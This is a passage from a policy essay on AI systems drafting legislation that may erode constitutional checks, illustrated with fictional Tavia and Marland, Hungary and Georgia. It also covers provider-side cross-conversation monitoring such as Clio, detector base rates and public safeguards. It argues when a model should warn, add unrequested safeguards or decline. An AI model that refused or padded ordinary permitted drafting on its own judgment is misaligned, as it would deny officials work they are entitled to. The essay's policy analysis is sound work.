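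| What is pending | Parliament's register of bills | Poor, because ministries' drafts are often secret | Ask, and state what the draft assumes |
| How to undo the rule | Constitution, rules on vetoes | Good on the votes needed, poor on who will have them | Add an expiry date |

Recent changes can be hard to reconstruct because a gazette may print only the words that an amendment adds or deletes, so a reader needs a consolidated text that incorporates them. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports that Germany has no official, public, machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes, and uses a private website instead.

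A model can try to combine the amendments itself, but mistakes build up. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites tests in which models produced exactly the right text for 50 per cent of single amendments and 21 per cent of chains of amendments. Georgia amended its election code more than 15 times in about three years after its 2021 local elections.

Even experts rely on others to tell them about pending measures. The Venice Commission's delegation, for example, learned from interviews in February 2025 that Georgia's parliament was discussing further changes to election administration. A model usually cannot find out what other ministries are drafting, though the official who requests a bill may be able to.

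A model should also separate facts about a court from guesses about it. It can report that the governing party chose six of nine judges without opposition votes, but it should not write as if it knew whether those judges will side with the party.

When a fact remains unknown, the model can state its assumption at the top of the draft, such as "This bill assumes that no single party can elect or dismiss a member." An official in Tavia who read that sentence would know at once that it was false. Without it, the official might never connect the two powers.

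### The Venice Commission's questions

The Venice Commission's *Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) gives a drafter a set of questions to ask. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and Parliamentary Assembly both endorsed it in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *The Rule of Law Checklist*. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) had called on states to build the checklist into their legislative drafting, so a ministry might reasonably want an AI system to use it.

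The ministry's bill makes it easier in both countries to break deadlocks between institutions, but in Tavia it also weakens the role of an independent, non-political body in elections.

The Venice Commission's Checklist also recommends that rules for electing constitutional judges include a way out of deadlock that does not discourage parties from first seeking agreement by a qualified majority. The same reasoning applies to electoral commissions, and the ministry's bill fails that test whenever one party can wait 30 days instead of agreeing.

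The Venice Commission also advises against changing the membership rules of electoral commissions less than a year before an election. It allows exceptions, including for changes that meet international standards and that government and opposition agree on after wide consultation. With ten months to go, Marland's parties could use that exception together, but Tavia's governing party could not use it alone.

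None of the Checklist's questions on lawmaking, checks and balances or constitutional review covers the combined effect of a new measure and existing ones. The Venice Commission calls the Checklist a "holistic guide", but a model that answered each question separately would record an improvement on deadlocks and a possible loss of independence, and might never examine the dismissal rule.

A drafting system could fill this gap by also checking which existing rules are harmless only because of the rule the bill changes. This bill weakens the two-thirds requirement, so the system would look for every power that the requirement used to limit, and in Tavia it would find the dismissal power.

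### How well models know current law

To judge a bill, an AI needs to know the law in force and the law that came before it. Prior and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on both, using 312 questions about German statutes.

One question concerned a tenant who objected by email to an eviction notice in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing, so an email would have been invalid, but parliament had since relaxed the rule. Models answering such questions from memory did very badly on changes made after their training data ended. Web search helped inconsistently. On questions about past events, models with web search tended to apply law that came into force only later.

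The best results came from systems that first worked out the relevant date and then searched only the provisions in force on that date. Newer models have since replaced all five and probably reason better, but their training data goes out of date too.

Both errors would matter for the electoral commission. A model with outdated knowledge might miss a new dismissal power. A model that confused old and new law might think the commission had always drawn electoral districts, and so overlook how much more valuable control of the commission had become.

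Asking a model about the relevant law is not enough to test whether it will apply that law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), models answered well when asked directly about older provisions and about which version applies when, but they still often applied the newer law to cases that the older law governed. *CLaw* (2025) found a similar gap on Chinese law. Models that recalled statutes accurately tended to reason better overall, but Doubao-1.5-Pro had strong recall and still did poorly at finding the right articles for a case.

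A model can do fairly well on a country's law without specialising in it. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best average among general-purpose models on a test of Chinese statutory law, at 0.747. Specialised legal models built on older systems did relatively poorly. The general models could still be weaker on tasks that required precise legal knowledge, and determining who may dismiss an election official requires such knowledge.

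Some researchers have used language models to find problems between provisions. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) combined language models with formal logic to find inconsistencies in the US tax code, and proposed warning legislative drafters of similar problems as they write. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used a model to look for vague or contradictory clauses in Greek legislation. The researchers expected the model to miss circular references that ran across two documents, because it would not be able to read the whole chain at once.

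A search for contradictions would not catch the problem in Tavia, because the bill and the dismissal rule are consistent with each other. But a program could use the formal method to search for a lawful series of steps by which a party with 55 per cent of the seats replaces the whole commission. It would find none under the old rules, but with the bill it would find that the party could dismiss the members, wait 30 days and elect new ones.

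Most legal benchmarks would not reveal whether a model can notice that individually lawful reforms combine into an unconstitutional whole. According to *CALRK-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about Korean law, legal benchmarks usually take the governing rule as fixed and measure how accurately a model applies it. *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether models know which version of a statute was in force on a given date, but this is still a test of finding the right law.

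A developer could test for the missing skill with pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair would contain the ministry's bill and a long file of existing laws, but only one file would include Tavia's dismissal rule. A model that gave the same advice both times would have missed the connection between the bill and the rule. The developer should also include pairs in which the extra rule is harmless, to catch models that warn about everything.

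### Ask, add safeguards, warn or decline

The model's questions to the official are most useful when the answers would change the draft and the model cannot look them up. For this bill, the model should first establish whether one party has a majority and whether parliament can dismiss members by simple majority. Both facts should be public, so the model can check them itself and ask only about pending bills. An official who has to answer seven questions about a one-page bill will probably stop using the system.

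The model can also draft the bill with safeguards, though each has a weakness:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of the rule after two years | A temporary fix becoming permanent | Members chosen under it may keep their five-year terms |
| Votes from both government and opposition parties | One party choosing alone | The governing party may control a nominal opposition party |
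| Start after the next election | A government using the rule to influence that election | The present vacancies remain |
| Six-month terms for members chosen by simple majority | A five-year reward for refusing to agree | The party can use the rule again |
| No use for seats that parliament emptied by dismissal | Replacing the whole commission | The party can still fill seats when terms end |

The six-month term is a weak limit if the governing party can refuse to agree for another 30 days and then use the rule again, because its candidates would hold the seat for about six months in every seven. A second failure to agree should therefore lead to a different method of appointment. The Venice Commission and ODIHR suggest a president or senior judge as possible alternatives to a smaller majority. That could work in Marland, but Tavia's president is a party ally and most of its senior judges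 owe their posts to the governing party. Choosing by lot among qualified candidates would be safer there.

The last safeguard in the table fits Tavia best because it separates the two powers that are dangerous together. It would barely constrain an honest government, since the ministry said it wanted to end deadlocks, not replace serving members. Parliament can remove the safeguard later, as Georgia's experience shows. A drafter can make removal somewhat harder by putting the safeguard in the constitution, if the ministry has the votes.

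The AI needs only a short note to warn the ministry, such as "Parliament can dismiss members by simple majority. Together with this bill, that would let one party replace the entire commission." The note would be useful even if the ministry rejected every safeguard, because the minister could no longer approve the combination by accident.

Refusing to help makes sense when the purpose is clearly bad, for instance if an official asks for a rule that will let the party control the count. It is a poor response when the purpose is uncertain. If one request in twenty came from a country like Tavia, a model that refused them all would turn away nineteen ministries with an ordinary problem for each one like Tavia's. Refusing might not even stop Tavia's ministry, since its own lawyers could write such a short bill in an afternoon.

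The model may also be wrong about the law. For example, it might refuse to draft a harmless bill because of a dismissal power that parliament had already repealed. If it instead drafted the bill and warned about that power, the ministry could correct the mistake and carry on.

For Marland, the model should draft the bill, perhaps with an expiry date in case one party later wins a majority. For Tavia, it should exclude dismissals, add a neutral way to settle repeated deadlocks, have the rule take effect after the election, and explain why. If Tavia's ministry then asked it to remove all these protections and gave no reason, the model would be justified in declining.

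### Should a drafter second-guess an elected government?

There is a serious case for leaving all this to the ministry. Drafters in many countries turn government policy into law whether or not they agree with it, because ministers, unlike drafters, answer to voters. Voters have even less control over an AI company. Safeguards that nobody requested could also change policy without debate, since busy officials tend to keep most of a competent first draft.

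Tavia's government might also be right about the deadlock. An opposition that expects to lose could block every nominee to the commission and then call the election illegitimate because the commission was incomplete. A model that treated every large majority as a threat would penalize parties for winning elections.

These are good reasons for a model not to impose its own policy, but a drafter who says nothing about a bill's effects serves the client badly. We would expect a human lawyer who noticed the dismissal rule to mention it. The model can address the worry about hidden policy by marking each safeguard as an addition, explaining it in a sentence and making it easy to delete. The ministry then makes the decision with more information.

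A government can claim a mandate to change pensions partly because voters can replace it if they dislike the result. That argument is weaker when a bill affects who will run the next election. So the model has a stronger reason to look into the context of an electoral bill than of a pension bill, even if both come from the same elected ministers.

The people who most need the warning may be outside the ministry. In its Checklist, the Venice Commission says that parliaments should tell the public when they use AI, and that AI must never replace democratic deliberation. It also says that governments should justify their bills in explanatory documents. If Marland's ministry published the model's note in such a document, the opposition could read it before the vote. Tavia's ministry could delete the note, and members of parliament would then receive the bill with no sign that anyone had noticed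 the problem.

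## What would checks across many requests require, and what would they risk?

Tavia's ministry could delete the model's warning because nobody outside the ministry had seen it. A pattern-level check would let someone other than the client examine many requests, or many laws, together. The range of requests or laws that person examines determines what they can find and whose work they have to read.

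| Where they look | What they must keep and link | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | The full text, including the oldest parts | Related work in other sessions |
| One client's account over time | All its sessions, linked by account | Work by other ministries |
| All users of one provider | Sessions from every account, linked by client or by the institution they affect | Work on other companies' systems, or on models a government runs itself |
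| Several providers | Shared records, and a way to recognise the same client | Work that people did without AI |
| The public record | Current laws, pending bills and appointments | Secret drafts, and informal control over office-holders |

Widening the search from one conversation to several providers catches more divided projects but exposes more drafts to more people. Searching the public record avoids this trade-off, because the record contains no private conversations and includes laws that people wrote without AI. But a bill appears there only when its sponsor publishes it, which may be days before the vote, as in Georgia.

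A private provider would also have to keep records for as long as the series of reforms takes to pass. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *API and data retention*. Hungary's parliament made its first three changes to the Constitutional Court several months apart. If officials had drafted each measure with AI in the month before it passed, a provider that deleted everything after 30 days would never have held two of them at once. Keeping records for a year would solve this, but a leak could then expose a year of unpublished government drafts.

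### What providers already look for

Anthropic has analysed conversations in bulk since at least 2024, using a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model describes each cluster, so analysts can study millions of conversations without reading them. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the right categories with 94 per cent accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so money is not the main obstacle.

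Clio has already exposed abuse that no single conversation revealed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. A provider can therefore detect at least one kind of harm that arises only from many requests together.

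But these accounts could be detected because they asked for nearly the same thing, while Hungary's two budget rules were dangerous together because they did different things. A system that groups requests by similarity would probably put the debt veto with other questions about public finance and the dissolution power with questions about parliaments. To connect them, it would have to group requests by client, or by the institution they affect, and then assess their combined effect.

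Clio's privacy protections would also hide a small programme. When Anthropic studies general usage, Clio discards clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum, which would exclude a programme of 20. In safety investigations, Anthropic does not apply this filter, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This lets Anthropic find smaller groups but weakens the privacy protections. Tamkin and colleagues warn that even so, Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, cannot establish intent, and may miss harm that someone spreads over several models. Clio also excludes certain trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

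Providers are now trying to combine monitoring with more confidentiality. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions without retaining them. The company would receive only a narrow safety signal. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that businesses with sensitive data resisted Anthropic's retention rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a new option to keep monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. This makes sense for a hospital protecting its patients, but it would leave a ministry that is weakening the courts in control of the evidence against it.

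The companies' reports on misuse focus on other dangers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Surveillance is the closest to the erosion of checks, since the cases include systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

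OpenAI's stated aims come closer. They include preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens" (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). But the case studies in the company's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) deal with scams, covert influence operations and the targeting of individuals.

In one OpenAI case, requests from a single account pointed to a wider operation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked for help editing status reports on other covert operations, from which OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. Governments write progress reports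 too, so a minister's briefing notes might reveal a programme more clearly than any of its bills.

These reports describe only selected cases, so someone at either company may have looked for constitutional erosion. But none of the seven areas Anthropic names covers it, and the cases OpenAI lists involve fraud, covert action or repression, which give investigators recognisable signs that a series of lawful bills would lack.

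Some projects also extend beyond one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hostile users may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Anthropic already shares some findings with other companies and the authorities. But sharing details of a spy's malicious software is much easier to justify than sharing an elected government's draft bills.

### What government contracts allow

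American federal agencies buy Claude and ChatGPT through agreements with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. A new GSA contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Under the clause, companies that provide services such as hosting, security and support may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the clause also overrides any conflicting vendor terms.

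The clause defines a category of information called "Government Usage Context", which includes records that together reveal how the government works or support an inference about its nonpublic priorities. The GSA thus recognised, as judges did in the mosaic theory of searches, that harmless records can be revealing when combined. Here the idea helps protect the government, with good reason, because a foreign intelligence service could learn a great deal from such records. But a provider that searched an agency's drafts for an unconstitutional pattern would be making the same kind of inference.

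The GSA's June draft set stricter conditions. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) describe technical controls that would stop a contractor's staff from viewing government data in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The draft also prohibited models from refusing to produce an analysis because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Under those terms, a vendor's staff could not review the data for a pattern, and its model could not decline the work because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

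Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may also relax its restrictions to suit a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the remaining safeguards sufficient. But a captured parliament can expand a ministry's legal authority, so legal authority is a weak guide to what the ministry should be able to do.

### Twenty conversations in a million

Suppose a provider had permission to search a million conversations about legal drafting held by officials, lawyers, students and campaigners. Of these, 20 belong to a real programme to remove constitutional checks. A detector catches 95 per cent of the 20 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

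| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the programme | 19 | 1 |
| Everything else | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

Only one alarm in 527 is true, even with a detector that sounds accurate, because almost every conversation it examines is innocent.

To leave no more false alarms than true ones, a second stage of review would therefore have to dismiss 9,981 of the 10,000 false alarms and keep all 19 true ones. It could wrongly flag only about 0.2 per cent of the innocent conversations it reviewed, even though all of them had already looked suspicious once.

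A second detector as good as the first would leave 18 true alarms and 100 false ones if the two made unrelated mistakes. They probably wouldn't, since an honest reform of the courts would look suspicious to both for the same reasons. If a tenth of the false alarms concern honest reforms that nobody can distinguish from the programme by reading the conversation, rereading won't remove those 1,000 alarms. The second stage would need outside evidence, such as who holds the majority and what else parliament has changed. A lawyer who spent four hours gathering it for each alarm would need about 40,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

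The provider could reduce false alarms by judging whole accounts. If the million conversations came from 10,000 clients, and one client ran the entire programme, the same error rates would give about 100 false alarms and a 95 per cent chance of catching that client. This works only if the programme runs through one account.

A stricter detector could also help, because investigators need to find only one of the 20 conversations to start looking for the rest. Suppose it catches 20 per cent of these conversations but flags only one innocent conversation in 10,000. On average it would raise four true alarms and 100 false ones. If it caught or missed each conversation independently, it would miss all 20 only about 1 per cent of the time.

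Both versions of the conversation detector rely on finding something suspicious within a single conversation, which a request for a debt veto may not contain. Looking for dangerous pairs of conversations would be more appropriate, but a million conversations form about 500 billion pairs. Even if only 1 per cent of pairs raised false alarms, there would be five billion false alarms.

The public record contains much less to search. Suppose a parliament passes 20 laws a year on courts, elections, auditors and the media, and 100 older laws on these subjects remain in force. The new laws form 190 pairs with one another and 2,000 with the older ones. At the same 1 per cent error rate, a reviewer would get about 22 false alarms a year, few enough to examine each one properly.

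Checking groups of three laws would be harder, since about 119,000 of them would include at least one new law. A reviewer could avoid this search by starting with the institutions. For the audit office, for example, the reviewer would ask what it can still do under all the current laws combined. A country with 20 important checks would need 20 such reviews a year, however many laws it had passed.

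### Surveillance, partisan error and private power

Many of the 10,000 false alarms would concern people doing lawful political work, because a detector for constitutional erosion has to look for requests about courts and elections. It might flag an opposition party drafting a judicial reform or a student writing about Orbán's election law.

Anthropic's experience in 2024 is a warning about such checks. In the months before the US elections, it used Clio to look for unknown risks in conversations about politics and voting. Tamkin and colleagues report that most of the election-related activity the company removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material. Anthropic's rules at the time prohibited this, and a company may set such limits. But campaigning is lawful, and it helps voters learn whom they could elect instead.

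A provider's records could also be dangerous if others obtained them. A government looking for its opponents might use a court order to get a list of everyone who had asked how to defend the constitutional court. To reduce such risks, Clio collects summaries instead of full conversations where possible and does not support analysis by location. A check on constitutional erosion would need to analyze requests by location, because the same bill can be harmless in Marland and dangerous in Tavia.

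Reviewers' political loyalties could lead them to make more false accusations against parties they dislike. Suppose half of the 10,000 false alarms concern parties that the reviewers like, and half concern parties they dislike. If they wrongly confirm 2 per cent of the alarms about parties they like and 6 per cent of the rest, they will make 100 false accusations against the parties they like and 300 against those they dislike. The overall error rate of 4 per cent would not show this difference. A provider could measure the bias by giving reviewers the same bill with the parties' names swapped and the seat numbers unchanged.

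Even an unbiased company would lack the authority to judge an elected government. A court normally hears both sides, explains its decision and answers to a higher court or to the public, but a company can close an account without doing any of these things. Developers already ask their models to consider whether power is legitimate, but a model that warns a minister about a danger still leaves the decision to the minister. A company that secretly searches its customers' work and acts on the results is making the decision itself.

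The company would also have a stake in the outcome. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give US federal agencies a 40 per cent discount on Claude while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. Critics could have called any alarm it raised about the US government that month a tactic in the lawsuit, and if it had found a pattern and stayed silent, they could have accused it of protecting its sales.

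These objections are weaker when the evidence is flagrant. If a provider's staff came across a plan to cancel an election, they would have good reason to report it. But screening each request separately could probably catch that plan anyway. The case for searching across customers depends on the ambiguous bills, where a company's judgment is least reliable.

### Keeping the judgment in public institutions

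Many governments already publish estimates of what a bill will cost. A *combined-impact statement* would similarly describe how a bill would affect checks on power. The sponsor would have to list each institution the bill affects, compare what it could do before and afterwards, and name the other laws and pending bills that the comparison depends on.

The sponsor of Hungary's dissolution power would have had to explain how parliament might fail to pass a budget by 31 March. An honest answer would have mentioned the Budget Council's veto. An AI system could write a first draft of the list from public laws, without access to anyone's conversations.

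The sponsor could still write an evasive statement, so it needs a reader with a reason to find fault. A parliamentary committee with an opposition chair could question the sponsor and require a delay if important answers were missing. To prevent the opposition from blocking everything, parliament could limit each delay to 30 days and allow only a few a year.

Hungary's experience suggests two further rules. The governing parties avoided public consultation by having individual MPs introduce most of their amendments, so the duty to publish a combined-impact statement should cover every bill, whoever introduces it. Because a divided opposition could not gather the quarter of MPs needed to petition the Constitutional Court, any party with a group in parliament should be able to ask for a review.

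Ministries could also publish a log of their official use of AI, showing which office used which system for which bill. The conversations could remain confidential for a few years, since ministers need room to consider ideas they later reject. Ministries could meanwhile publish a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A later inquiry could then confirm that nobody had altered the records and reconstruct which drafts belonged together. It would miss work that officials did on private accounts or never logged.

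Automatic alerts to an independent body, such as an ombudsman, would be the most intrusive of these options. A provider's system would report only that, for example, two ministries were drafting bills that affected the same court. The ombudsman could then ask the ministries for the drafts under a law that set out who may see them and how to object. Parliament would have to authorise this, because contracts like the American one restrict what providers may do with government data. The alerts should cover only official accounts working on bills, or the ombudsman would receive the 10,000 false alarms that the provider could not handle.

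Combined-impact statements with parliamentary review look like the best place to start, since they cost little and require no surveillance. Their main disadvantage is that the review begins only when a bill becomes public. If a government regularly passed bills within days, a minimum period between publication and the vote would probably help more than access to its private drafts.

### If the checks were already captured

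A warning helps only if someone is willing to act on it. In Hungary in 2014, sending a warning to the State Audit Office, parliament and the Constitutional Court would have added little protection, because one party had chosen or controlled most of the people who would have received it.

At least some recipients must therefore be outside that party's control. Opposition parties, journalists, judges' associations and foreign bodies could all receive the same alert. The Venice Commission is independent of any one government, but it can be slow, as President Sulyok found. The European Commission can take a member state to court, but this often takes years and does not help countries outside the EU.

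Automatic publication would be the best safeguard. The law could require each combined-impact statement and alert to appear on a fixed date, without any official's approval. A captured parliament could repeal that requirement, but it would have to do so openly. In an EU country, the ban on regression might give the Court of Justice grounds to object, although nobody has tested whether the ban would protect such a rule.

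The public would then have to respond, as Israelis did in 2023. Scheppele had publicly warned about Hungary's two budget rules by 2013, but the Budget Council kept its veto for another thirteen years.
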